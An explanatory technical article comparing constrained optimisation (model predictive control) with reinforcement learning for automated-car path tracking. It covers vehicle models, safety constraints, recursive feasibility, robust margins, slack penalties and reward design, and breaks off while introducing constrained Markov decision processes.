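# Safety constraints and tracking error in learned driving control, compared with constrained optimisation

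## What does a low-level driving controller do, and which limits must it keep?

A low-level driving controller in an automated driving system turns a planned path and speed into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many times a second, it must keep the car close to the plan while respecting the limits of the road, tyres and actuators and avoiding obstacles. Engineers mainly build such controllers either as an optimiser that solves a small constrained problem at every time step, or as a neural network trained through trial and error by reinforcement learning, mostly in simulation. Usually the car can follow the plan without breaking a limit. When it can't, the two kinds of controller handle the conflict differently and offer different guarantees.

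### The control layer

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Car Path Planning and Control*, divide an automated car's software into perception, planning and control. Perception estimates where the car is and what surrounds it. Paden, Čáp and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles*, divide planning and control into four layers. A route planner picks the roads, a behavioural layer picks the manoeuvre, a motion planner turns the manoeuvre into a path or a trajectory, and a feedback controller computes the commands and corrects deviations. A path is a curve, and a trajectory also specifies when the car should reach each point on it. The planner's path and speed profile together make up the reference trajectory.

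*Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) proposes an architecture in which the planner updates ten times a second and the controller a hundred times. Its speed controller is a proportional-integral-derivative controller, which adds up the present speed error, its accumulated past and its rate of change, each with a fixed weight. The formula contains no limits or obstacles. According to Polack and colleagues, the planner usually deals with obstacles, and the controller follows the trajectory on the assumption that it is safe within some margin. But if the planner's model of the car is too simple, the plan may contain motions that the car cannot perform, and then the assumption fails.

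The boundary between layers varies between systems. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2026), the race car's tracking controller outputs a steering angle and a desired acceleration, and another routine converts the acceleration into throttle, brake pressure and gear. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines planning and control in one controller that takes in both the reference and the obstacles.

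### Tracking error

Three numbers describe how far a car is from its reference at a given instant. The lateral error $d$ is the signed perpendicular distance from the path. The heading error $\alpha$ is the angle between the car's direction and the path's. The speed error is $v - v_{\text{ref}}$. If the reference is a trajectory, the car can also be ahead of schedule or behind it. Yang and colleagues capture this by comparing the car's position with the position due at the same time step.

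Over a drive of $N$ samples, two summaries are common, the root mean square and the maximum:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_d=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} d_k^2},\qquad d_{\max}=\max_k |d_k|.$$

Root mean square error can hide large deviations that the maximum error reveals. A car that stays 0.1 m off the line for 99% of a drive and 3 m off for the remaining 1% has a root mean square error of only 0.32 m, but it may have spent that 1% in the opposite lane. Sagmeister and colleagues use the maximum for another reason. Their controller is allowed to leave the line on purpose as long as its predicted motion stays inside a permitted tube, so a large average error does not indicate poor control.

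### Two models of the car

To predict what a command will do, a designer needs a model of the vehicle. The simplest in practical use is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and lets neither slip sideways. Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, write it in path coordinates, also called Frenet coordinates, where $s$ is the distance travelled along the path:

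$$\dot s=\frac{v\cos\alpha}{1-d\,\kappa(s)},\qquad \dot d=v\sin\alpha,\qquad \dot\alpha=\frac{v\tan\delta}{L}-\kappa(s)\,\dot s,\qquad \dot\delta=u_1,\qquad \dot v=u_2.$$

Here $\delta$ is the angle of the front wheel, $L$ is the distance between the axles, and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the path, which is one over its radius. The commands are the steering rate $u_1$ and the acceleration $u_2$. In the second equation, lateral error grows whenever the car's heading differs from the path's direction. The third compares the car's turning rate with the path's. The denominator in the first accounts for the shorter distance around the inside of a bend. It reaches zero at the bend's centre of curvature, where the coordinates are no longer valid.

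The model also gives the sideways acceleration, $a_{\text{lat}} = v^2\tan\delta/L$. If a car tracks the reference perfectly, $d=0$ and $\alpha=0$ throughout, so the third equation gives $\tan\delta/L=\kappa$, and therefore $a_{\text{lat}}=v^2\kappa$. The reference alone then determines how much sideways force the tyres must provide.

Real tyres do slip. A dynamic model adds the car's mass, its resistance to rotation and the forces at the tyres. Sideways force depends on the slip angle, the angle between where a tyre points and where it travels. For small angles the force rises in proportion, and models with "linear tyres" stop there. At larger angles the curve flattens and peaks. This is saturation, and past it more steering brings no more grip. The peak is roughly the same in every direction, so braking and cornering share one budget, the friction circle:

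$$\sqrt{a_{\text{long}}^2+a_{\text{lat}}^2}\le \mu g,$$

with $\mu$ the friction coefficient between tyre and road and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. Alrifaee (2026), in *Vehicle Models*, a set of lecture slides, calls the circle a good approximation because the peak forces along and across the tyre are almost identical.

Polack and colleagues accept the kinematic model up to a lateral acceleration of $0.5\mu g$, a limit taken from their earlier comparison with a detailed simulation on curves of constant radius. For the dynamic model with linear tyres, *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites one earlier work that limits it to 0.4 g and another that limits it to 0.2 g. On a dry road with $\mu$ near 1, the kinematic model's limit is about 0.5 g, so it is accepted over a wider range than the dynamic model even though it is cruder. This probably reflects how much error each group would tolerate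 more than anything about tyres.

Sagmeister and colleagues measured how simplifying a vehicle model affects its predictions of tracking error. They took a recorded lap at Monza, with speeds up to 267 km/h and lateral accelerations up to 15 m/s², and reran it in simulation with the same controller and a series of vehicle models, thirty runs for each. Their full model's prediction of the real car's maximum lateral error was off by about 0.1 m. Models with simplified tyres, and one that merged the left and right wheels, were off by 0.3 to 0.4 m, over 40% of the true value. Nearly all the models predicted smaller errors than the real car made. For most simplifications the discrepancy grew steeply towards the limit of grip, but leaving out actuator delay also made predictions worse at gentle accelerations. In the hardest cornering, a 10% change in tyre grip had more than 18 times the effect of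 any simplification. A stiff race car near its limit is very different from a family car in town, but the grip result illustrates the risk of model mismatch, the difference between the vehicle in the designer's model and the vehicle on the road. A detailed model with the wrong friction coefficient can be worse than a crude one with the right coefficient.

### The limits

A constraint is a limit written as an inequality. Three published set-ups show the usual constraints and how much their values vary. The third column describes the set-up in *Frenet-Cartesian Model Representations for Automotive Obstacle Avoidance within Nonlinear MPC* (Reiter, Nurkanović and colleagues, 2022).

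| Limit | Sabaa and Emam | Reiter and colleagues | Polack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | ±0.6 rad | ±0.3 rad | depends on speed |
| Steering rate | ±0.4 rad/s | ±0.39 rad/s | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Acceleration and braking | ±2.5 m/s² | ±10 kN on 1,160 kg, about ±8.6 m/s² | −8 to +6 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 0.5 μg, about 4.9 m/s² at μ = 1 |
| Road edge | ±5 m from the path | ±8.5 m, in the scenario with trucks | tolerance around the path |
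| Obstacles | none | ellipse, circles or a separating line | parabola around each obstacle |

Limits on commands are easy to enforce because a line of code can clip any command that exceeds them, such as reducing a steering rate of 0.5 to a limit of 0.4. Limits on lateral acceleration, and on how close the car gets to road edges and obstacles, are harder to enforce because they restrict the car's state. The state responds to commands only after a delay, so clipping the command once the car has crossed the road edge is too late to prevent the violation.

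Designers also differ in how strictly they enforce limits. A hard constraint may never be broken, while breaking a soft one adds a penalty to the objective. Reiter and colleagues make every limit in their column hard. Polack and colleagues keep only the actuator limits hard. For the road, the obstacles and the validity of their model, they add slack variables, extra unknowns that measure how far the solution oversteps each limit, and penalise the square of each one. How firmly these soft limits hold depends on the weights. With the weights Polack and colleagues chose, one time step with the steering 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees) beyond the valid range adds the same penalty as one step at 1 m/s off the target speed. Because the slack is squared, small oversteps add very little to the objective.

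Sabaa and Emam treat the lateral acceleration limit of 2.5 m/s² as an aim rather than a hard constraint, and report the resulting accelerations afterwards. Neither the optimiser's cost nor the learned controller's reward has a separate term for lateral acceleration. Sabaa and Emam instead account for it by lowering the reference speed in bends.

### One problem, two conflicts

Yang and colleagues put tracking and safety into a single formula, which suits both kinds of controller:

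$$\min_{u_k,\dots,u_{T-1}}\ \sum_{i=k}^{T}\sqrt{e_i^{\top}We_i}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{k\le i\le T}H_i\le 0,\qquad s_{i+1}=f(s_i,u_i).$$

The vector $e_i$ holds the errors in position, speed and heading at step $i$, and the matrix $W$ weights them against one another. The car's full state is $s_i$, and $f$ is the vehicle model, which gives the next state from the current state and command. $H_i$ is a safety value that is positive whenever the car breaks a limit, for instance the largest of several scaled constraint values. The formula sums the errors over the drive but uses only the largest safety value, so an hour of careful driving cannot offset one second across the road edge. A limit of this form is called a state-wise constraint, as opposed to a cap on the average or expected total of violations.

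A controller can have zero tracking error and still violate $H\le 0$, as two cases show. If zero error always satisfied the constraint, the constraint would have no effect and good tracking would be enough for safe driving.

Take the S-curve on which Sabaa and Emam test, whose tightest curvature is 0.11 per metre, a radius of about 9 m. Suppose the reference speed is 8 m/s throughout, the top speed in their set-up. Perfect tracking then means a lateral acceleration of $8^2\times 0.11\approx 7$ m/s², nearly three times their limit of 2.5. The highest admissible speed on the path is

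$$v=\sqrt{\frac{2.5}{0.11}}\approx 4.8\ \text{m/s}.$$

So the controller has to accept some error. It could hold its speed and cut the corner, but at 8 m/s the limit requires a radius of 25.6 m. If the bend turned through a right angle, that line would pass almost 7 m inside the reference, outside the 5 m corridor. The controller therefore has to slow down. Braking from 8 to 4.8 m/s at 2.5 m/s² takes 1.3 seconds and about 8 m of road, so it must begin before the bend, while every tracking error is still zero. A controller that reacts only to present errors will brake too late. And if $\mu$ is below about 0.72, the tyres cannot supply 7 m/s², and the car runs wide whatever the command.

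A good planner prevents this by capping the reference speed at $\sqrt{a_{\text{lat,max}}/|\kappa|}$, as Sabaa and Emam do, but the cap leaves no margin for steering corrections. Their model has 4 m between the axles. At 4.8 m/s in the tightest part of the bend, an extra 3 degrees of steering to correct a lateral error raises the lateral acceleration from 2.5 to about 2.85 m/s², which exceeds the limit.

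In the other case, a car has stopped on the reference path since the planner's last update, so zero tracking error would mean a collision. Two cars 1.9 m wide touch when their centre lines are 1.9 m apart, so passing requires a lateral error of more than 1.9 m. Waiting behind the stopped car causes a position error that grows by 8 m every second if the trajectory moves on at 8 m/s. Yang and colleagues point out that this situation also undermines the textbook proof of stability under constraints, because the proof requires a safe region around the point of zero error, which may not exist when an obstacle is on the reference.

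### Optimal control and reinforcement learning

Optimal control is the older of the two theories that address this problem. Lev Pontryagin and Richard Bellman developed much of it in the 1950s. An optimal control problem consists of a state, a control, equations of motion, a cost and any constraints. Solving it means finding the control that minimises the total cost within those constraints. When the equations are linear, the cost is quadratic and there are no inequalities, the solution is a simple feedback law that multiplies the state by a precomputed matrix. Such a simple law is rarely available for a car with limits. The usual numerical method divides the future into steps, treats the state and command at each step as unknowns, and passes the whole problem to a solver. Reiter and colleagues use 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. Model predictive control (MPC) applies the first command, measures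 the state again and repeats the calculation. The solver needs an explicit model, and on a problem with bends and obstacles it may find a solution that is only the best among nearby ones.

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead of a solver. At each step the learning program, or agent, receives a description of the state, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward over time. The simpler theory assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many algorithms need no equations for that dependence, only a simulator to sample from. The policy of Sabaa and Emam is a neural network with 14 inputs. Eight describe the present, including lateral error, heading error, speed and steering angle, and the other six give the curvature and reference speed 5, 15 and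 30 m ahead. The network outputs the steering rate and the acceleration. The reward increases with progress along the path and decreases with lateral error, speed error, steering, hard acceleration and energy use. Leaving the corridor incurs a single deduction of 5 and ends the run.

A reward describes one step only. The value function covers what follows, as the expected sum of future rewards under the current policy:

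$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. At 0.99 and ten steps a second, as in Sabaa and Emam, a reward about seven seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. Many methods train two networks together, an actor that holds the policy and a critic that estimates the value function, and use the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Because these estimates include later rewards, training can favour braking before the bend even though the immediate reward for it is negative. Yang and colleagues train two critics, one for the sum of future tracking errors and one for the worst future value of $H$.

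## How does constrained optimisation keep a car within its limits, and when does it fail?

Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead by solving a constrained optimisation problem at every time step, whereas a trained policy learns to account for future motion before the drive. If the solver finds a feasible solution, the predicted motion respects every hard limit. Whether the car's real motion does too depends on how accurate the prediction is and on what happens after the prediction ends.

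### One cycle

A small race car controller shows all the parts. Baader, Bergerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle Prediction Model for Enhanced MPC Path Tracking in Formula Student Driverless*, describe a 195 kg electric car for a student competition on narrow tracks marked with cones. A separate controller handles the speed, so the optimiser only steers. It repeats four steps:

1. It takes the latest measurement of the car's position, heading, velocities and steering angle.
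2. The vehicle model predicts where a sequence of ten steering changes, 0.1 seconds apart, would take the car.
3. A solver adjusts the sequence to make the cost as low as possible while the predicted states respect the constraints.
4. The controller applies the first steering command, keeps the rest only as a starting guess, and measures again.

With the team's numbers filled in, the problem in step 3 amounts to

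$$\min\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(100\,e_{c,k}^2+30\,e_{l,k}^2+10\,\dot\delta_k^2\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_{\min}\le\delta_k\le\delta_{\max},\quad |e_{c,k}|\le w_k-2.45\,\sigma_k,$$

together with the vehicle model. The errors $e_c$ and $e_l$ are the predicted distances from the reference across the path and along it, and $\dot\delta$ is the steering rate. The room between the path and the track edge is $w_k$. The model also estimates its own uncertainty, as a standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and the controller keeps 2.45 of these away from the edge. The factor comes from a confidence level of 95%.

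Engineers choose almost all of this by hand. With these weights, and with distances in metres and angles in radians, being 10 cm off the path carries the same penalty as turning the steering at 0.32 rad/s, about 18 degrees per second. Other weights would make the car steer more gently but stray more from the path, and the theory does not determine which weights are right. Engineers also choose the confidence level, the model and the horizon length (how far ahead the controller predicts).

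A longer horizon gives earlier warning but makes the optimisation problem larger. In *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles*, Brown, Funke and colleagues (2016) wanted to look 4 seconds ahead in steps of 0.01 seconds, short enough to capture the start of a skid. That would have taken 400 steps, and their computer could handle only 30, so they used ten short steps followed by steps of 0.2 seconds. With the long steps, a stationary obstacle seemed to jump from one predicted point to the next, because the points moved along with the car. A step of adjustable length between the short and long ones prevented this by tying the later points to fixed places on the road. They also set the speed in advance, because optimising speed and steering together would have made the problem non-convex, meaning it could have several separate solutions, each better than any nearby alternative.

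### What happens after the last step

A plan can respect the limits for its whole length and still lead to a crash just after it ends. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs $20^2/(2\times 5)=40$ m to stop. If the planning horizon is one second, the optimiser ignores an obstacle until it is 20 m away. Until then, holding speed is an admissible plan. A moment later no plan is admissible, and even if the car brakes fully from 20 m, it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

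A four-second horizon would solve this at the price of more computing. A cheaper repair is to require that the car can still stop from the last predicted state. If $p_N$ is the distance covered by the end of the horizon, $v_N$ the speed there and $D$ the distance to the obstacle, the condition is

$$p_N+\frac{v_N^2}{2\times 5}\le D.$$

Holding 20 m/s for one second and then braking fully takes $20+40$ m. That plan is inadmissible once the obstacle is closer than 60 m, so the controller must plan some braking within that second. At 40 m, full braking is the only admissible plan. The car's sensors must detect the obstacle from at least that far away.

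The final states that satisfy such a condition form a terminal set. The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the controller has an admissible plan that ends in a state from which the car can stop. After the car carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still admissible, and one more step of braking at the end completes it. So the next problem has at least one solution, and so does every later one. This property is called recursive feasibility. The controller doesn't have to follow the leftover plan, which only has to exist. Control barrier functions and predictive safety filters also rely on a set of states that the car can always stay inside, but use it to check commands from another controller.

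*Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) uses a terminal set of this kind for highway driving, on the grounds that requiring a complete stop within the horizon would severely limit performance. Lower speeds make that requirement practical in town. Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments*, predict five seconds ahead and require the car to be stationary at the end. Their top speed is 15.3 m/s and their braking limit is 5 m/s². The brakes in their model also lag by about half a second, so a stop from top speed takes about 3.6 seconds, which fits within the horizon. The same lag would increase the 40 m in the example above to about 50 m.

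### What the guarantee assumes

Batkovic and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (2020), which proves recursive feasibility for a car among other road users. The theorem requires that the problem is solvable at the start and that the reference trajectory is itself drivable. There must also be a safe state, here standstill, in which the car can remain without breaking any limit. Finally, predictions about other road users may only become less restrictive with time. If the controller has counted a place as free at a given future moment, later predictions must not show that somebody could be there at that moment.

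To satisfy this last condition, Batkovic and colleagues compute every position that a pedestrian could reach, assuming that pedestrians keep roughly to pavements and crossings. They also simulated a case where the condition fails. A pedestrian walked out from behind a wall, and the controller planned only for people it could detect. It detected the pedestrian after about 1.5 seconds and braked fully, but still hit them. In a second run, the controller assumed that somebody might be behind the wall, so it approached more slowly and yielded. When nobody appeared, it slowed for the corner but did not stop.

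For the standstill condition, the proof also assumes that nobody walks into a stationary car. That is reasonable for a parked car but less so for one that has stopped in the middle of a junction, a case that Batkovic and colleagues leave open. They then ran the controller on a Volvo XC90 at a closed test track, where the car turned left across two pedestrian crossings, stopping for one pedestrian and passing ahead of another. The pedestrians were simulated because the car had no working vision system. The test therefore showed that the method runs in real time on a real car, but gave little evidence about whether real people satisfy the assumptions.

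Other proofs for driving have similar conditions. *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (2018) proves recursive feasibility for a road of fixed curvature, so the proof does not cover the entrance to a bend. The guarantee in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) holds only if the surrounding vehicles obey the traffic rules.

### Envelopes near the limit of grip

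Being able to stop doesn't help a car that is already spinning. For driving near the friction limit, engineers therefore add constraints on the skid itself. Beal and Gerdes, in *Model Predictive Control for Vehicle Stabilization at the Limits of Handling*, defined a region of stable motion, the stable-handling envelope, and proved that a suitable controller can keep the car inside it. The envelope limits two quantities. One is the yaw rate $r$, the speed at which the car rotates about its vertical axis. The other is the sideslip $\beta$, the angle between where the car points and where it travels:

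$$|r|\le\frac{\mu g}{v},\qquad |\beta|\le\theta_{\text{peak}}+\frac{l_r\,r}{v}.$$

In a steady bend the lateral acceleration is $v\,r$, so the first limit keeps the car from turning faster than friction allows. In the second, $l_r$ is the distance from the centre of mass to the rear axle, and $\theta_{\text{peak}}$ is the slip angle at which the rear tyres give their greatest sideways force. The rear slip angle is roughly $\beta-l_r r/v$, so this limit keeps the rear tyres short of saturation, beyond which the car tends to spin. A steering controller in *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026) still enforces both boundaries of this envelope.

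Brown and colleagues combined the first envelope with a second, $e_{\min}\le e\le e_{\max}$, which limits the lateral error $e$ to keep the car between the road edges and clear of obstacles. The controller follows the path as closely as it can within both envelopes, and leaves the path when staying on it would take the car outside either one. On a test car, the controller acted early to get round a hairpin too tight for the set speed.

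Both envelopes depend on the friction coefficient, which a car can't measure before it reaches a patch of road. Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, showed the consequences with a Volkswagen GTI driving round a left-hand bend at 5 m/s. An ordinary MPC controller that assumed snow ($\mu=0.25$) followed the centre line well on snow. When the bend was polished ice ($\mu=0.10$), the same controller followed the centre line into the bend, lost grip, crossed the road boundary and recovered only on the snow beyond. By the yaw-rate limit, the tightest turn at 5 m/s has a radius of about 10 m on snow and 25 m on ice, so no steering could have kept the car on the road once it was on the ice.

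To remedy this, Alsterda and colleagues computed two plans at once, one for snow and one for ice. Both began with the same command, so the car could follow the path and still switch to the ice plan if needed. The controller swung wide and turned in early to flatten the bend. On ice the car still drifted 20 cm over the road edge, though this was a much smaller violation. Besides the ice itself, part of the cause was that the controller approximated the tyre curve with straight lines, so it sometimes overestimated the force the tyres could give on ice. It also could only steer, because the speed was set in advance. Alsterda and colleagues concede that slowing down may have been the simplest solution.

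### Margins and their price

Robust MPC allows for model errors in general instead of one named emergency. The designer states how large the errors can be, and the controller works out a tube around the predicted motion that should contain every motion those errors could cause. It then moves each limit inwards by the width of the tube. Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2026), in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, replace a limit $h\le 0$ by

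$$h+cR\le 0,\qquad \dot R=-\lambda R+\phi.$$

The tube's size is $R$, and $c$ converts it into a margin for each limit. Uncertainty about the tyres and outside forces widens the tube at the rate $\phi$, which is high in hard cornering. Feedback narrows it at the rate $\lambda$, because the controller will correct deviations. The first predicted step keeps its full range, and later steps lose more of theirs.

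Bongard and colleagues designed the tube for an error of 2.5% in peak tyre grip. They then tested it on a simulated Formula One circuit, changing the tyre parameters by 5% and adding a steady sideways and lengthways push. The ordinary MPC controller overestimated the available grip, its optimisation problem repeatedly had no solution, and the car broke both the track and the acceleration limits. With the tube, the car drove more slowly in the hard corners and stayed within both limits. In another test, they halved the maximum grip of the rear tyres along part of the first corner. The car with the ordinary controller was already using all its grip and spun, while the car with the tube controller had entered the corner more slowly and recovered.

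These results are better than the theory guarantees, since the test errors exceeded the design errors. This suggests that the tube is wide. The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the team set the narrowing rate partly from simulated drives after the provable value came out too small. A real car with a different kind of error could leave the tube.

The more uncertainty a safety margin has to cover, the more it slows the car. Cornering speed is proportional to the square root of friction, so holding back 5% of grip lowers speed by about 2.5%. Taking every bend on a dry road ($\mu=1$) as if it were icy ($\mu=0.1$) would lower it by 68%. This is why Alsterda and colleagues call robust MPC impractically cautious for public roads, where the uncertainties are many and large. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reduces the caution by estimating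 the disturbance while driving, for instance from the curvature of the road ahead, but the estimates fluctuate and need smoothing before the controller can use them. On banked and hilly race tracks, *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* (2026) lets the tube grow along the horizon, so the controller holds back acceleration and track width mainly in the later part of its plan.

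Stochastic MPC models the errors with a probability distribution and accepts a small chance of violating the constraints, as with the Formula Student margin of 2.45 standard deviations. This is less cautious than covering the worst case, but many stochastic schemes lose recursive feasibility, because an unlikely disturbance can push the car into a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* restores recursive feasibility by keeping a fail-safe trajectory in reserve.

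### When no plan satisfies the limits

If the car is already over a limit, or can't avoid crossing one, a problem with hard constraints has no solution and the solver returns no usable command. In their survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend penalising violations in practice instead of forbidding them. Polack and colleagues do this with slack variables for the road and obstacle constraints.

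The shape of the penalty matters a great deal. Suppose a faulty reference line lies 1 m beyond the road edge, and the tracking cost is the squared distance from that line. Let $x$ be how far the car goes over the edge. With a squared penalty the controller minimises

$$(x-1)^2+\rho x^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=\frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

A weight of 100 leaves the car 1 cm beyond the edge, and no finite weight removes the violation completely. With a penalty of $\rho x$, every weight of 2 or more gives exactly $x=0$. This kind of penalty is exact, meaning that the solution meets the limits if they can be met and otherwise makes the violation as small as possible, provided the weight is large enough for the worst conflict. If the line lay 3 m beyond the edge, the weight would have to be at least 6.

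Some designers still prefer squared penalties. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at the truck automation company Torc Robotics treated even collision avoidance and the road edge as soft constraints. They chose squared penalties because the solver ran more reliably with them. In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the controller did as well as a replay of the human driver when averaged over sixteen safety and traffic rules. It did worse on some individual rules, with compliance 2.1 percentage points lower for staying on the drivable surface and 2.3 points lower for the speed limit, mostly in scenes where its route differed a lot from the human's. The squared penalty is one reason compliance with the safety rules stayed just below 100%.

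Slack also changes what "feasible" means. *AutoMPC* (2025), a software package that generates MPC code for cars, advertises guaranteed feasibility at all times, which it attributes to soft state constraints. This guarantees that the problem has a solution, but not that the car stays on the road. In the simulated collision with the pedestrian behind the wall, the problem remained feasible throughout because Batkovic and colleagues had softened the collision constraint with an exact penalty.

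The weights also determine which limit the car exceeds first. In the ice test, Alsterda and colleagues weighted slack on the road edge ten times as heavily as slack on stability, so the car left the stable-handling envelope to stay on the road. That priority may be right for a car about to hit a wall, but it is the engineer's judgement.

### When the model is wrong

In the Formula Student study, Baader and colleagues measured how errors in the model lead to driving errors. They tested three models in the same controller. The first used only physics. The second added a correction from Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that learned the remaining error during the drive. The third, their own, combined simple physics with one correction learned from earlier runs and another learned during the drive. The controller drove two simulated laps with each model on a deliberately slippery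 surface.

Path error rose and fell with prediction error. With the physical model, the car began to oscillate as it accelerated out of a corner onto the long straight. With the second model, it did much the same on the first lap but steadied on the next, when the model had enough data. The car was steady from the start with the team's model, whose prediction error was 57% lower than the physical model's and 32% lower than the second model's. The ranking was the same in one lap with the real car.

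Prediction error and path error are correlated, but it is less clear which causes the other. A bad prediction makes the car oscillate, but Baader and colleagues also point out that oscillation takes the car into states where the model predicts even worse. Some of the correlation therefore comes from path error increasing prediction error. Because each error can worsen the other, there is reason to take small model errors seriously near the limit of grip. The evidence is thin, consisting of two simulated laps and one real lap, with no figure for the strength of the correlation.

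In a side test on recorded data, adding the correction from earlier runs to the simple physical model cut the reported median error from 0.445 to 0.186 but raised the largest error from 2.44 to 4.13. A correction that usually helps can therefore increase the error in unusual moments, when the car is most likely to break a constraint. The controller also looks only one second ahead and has no terminal set, so its design doesn't guarantee that the next optimisation problem will have a solution.

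### Local minima and deadlines

Recursive feasibility guarantees that a solution exists, but the solver still has to find it. If there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, the car can pass on the left or the right, but any plan between the two leads to a collision. Most solvers improve the previous plan in small steps, so they stay on the side where they started even after the other side has become better. According to the survey by Reiter and colleagues, solvers are guaranteed to reach the best overall solution only when the problem is convex. One option is to solve for each alternative separately. Batkovic and colleagues solved up to three versions of each problem in parallel, one for each choice of whom to let pass, and applied the solution with the lowest objective value.

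The other difficulty is that the time a solver needs for a general nonlinear problem often has no upper bound, whereas a neural network takes about the same time for every command. A common shortcut, the real-time iteration, improves the previous plan once and applies the result, which may not satisfy the limits exactly. Batkovic and colleagues used it and never needed more than 40 of the 50 milliseconds available. Hajieghrary and colleagues allowed their solver 90 milliseconds in each 100-millisecond cycle. The median solve took 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 104, longer than the whole cycle. When time runs out, their controller runs the unfinished plan's commands through the vehicle model, so the resulting motion obeys the model's equations but may still cross a road edge.

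A controller therefore needs a fallback for when the solver returns a plan late or not at all. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes several, including a second optimisation that only looks for a way to stop inside the permitted area and can run in parallel on a separate controller. *Efficient Hybrid Hard–Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) drops the soft goals and solves once more, keeping the distance and speed limits as hard constraints. Its guarantee still covers only the steps at which the solver returned an acceptable plan, and only as far as the vehicle model and the predictions about other road users are right.

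## How is a driving policy trained to weigh tracking error against safety?

Most trained policies do not solve a constrained optimisation problem while the car drives. The network turns each observation into a command in a single pass, so the safety limits affect that command only through what the network learned in training. The designer therefore has to build the limits into the training objective. The objective determines what the policy would guarantee if training found the best possible solution, which it seldom does.

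### A single weighted reward

The simplest method treats safety as one more term in the reward. Suppose that cutting a corner earns an extra 0.05 through faster progress, and that leaving the road costs 5, the deduction Sabaa and Emam chose. If cutting the corner carries a probability $p$ of leaving the road, it pays on average whenever

$$0.05-5p>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<0.01.$$

A policy that maximises expected reward accepts up to a 1% risk of leaving the road at every such corner. At that limit, the car would have a 63% chance of leaving the road at least once in 100 corners.

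This calculation leaves out the reward that the car loses when the run ends. If the rest of the drive would have earned another 20, leaving the road lowers the total reward by 25, and the acceptable risk falls to 0.2%. Future reward can also be negative, for instance when the penalties for tracking error outweigh the reward for progress. If the rest of the drive is worth −4, leaving the road lowers the total by only 1, and the acceptable risk rises to 5%. The acceptable risk therefore depends on every other weight in the reward as well as on the deduction of 5.

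Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this reasoning into a test for published reward functions. They compared three trips: a car that stays parked, one that reaches its destination and one that crashes halfway. If $G$ is the total reward of a trip, the reward function rates driving and staying parked equally when the probability $p$ of success satisfies

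$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

For example, let the totals be 0 for staying parked, 10 for a successful 10 km trip and −90 for a crash. Then $p=0.9$, which means nine successful trips for every crash. Those nine trips plus the half trip before the crash add up to 95 km, so driving scores higher than parking under this reward function as long as the car covers more than 95 km per crash.

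Knox and colleagues could apply the test to nine reward functions from research on driving in general. Seven gave a higher total for the trip with the crash than for staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would have scored as well as not driving. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

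Designers set the weights mostly by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the trained policy drove acceptably. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the main vehicle safety standards contain no definition of safety that a designer could put into a reward. The review also found that many reward functions penalise only collisions, not near misses. Some designs account for near misses with a continuous measure of risk, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle.

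In the first example, limiting the risk to one in a million per corner would require raising the deduction to 50,000. An untrained policy leaves the road constantly, so with such a large penalty it may learn that standing still is best. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves, but the designer still has to know what the full value should be.

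If training succeeds perfectly, a policy trained on a weighted reward has the highest possible expected total reward. The objective sets no limit on how often the car breaks a constraint.

### A cap on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps safety out of the reward. Each step has a reward $r_t$ and a separate safety cost $c_t$, for instance 1 whenever the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a cap $d$ on the expected total cost:

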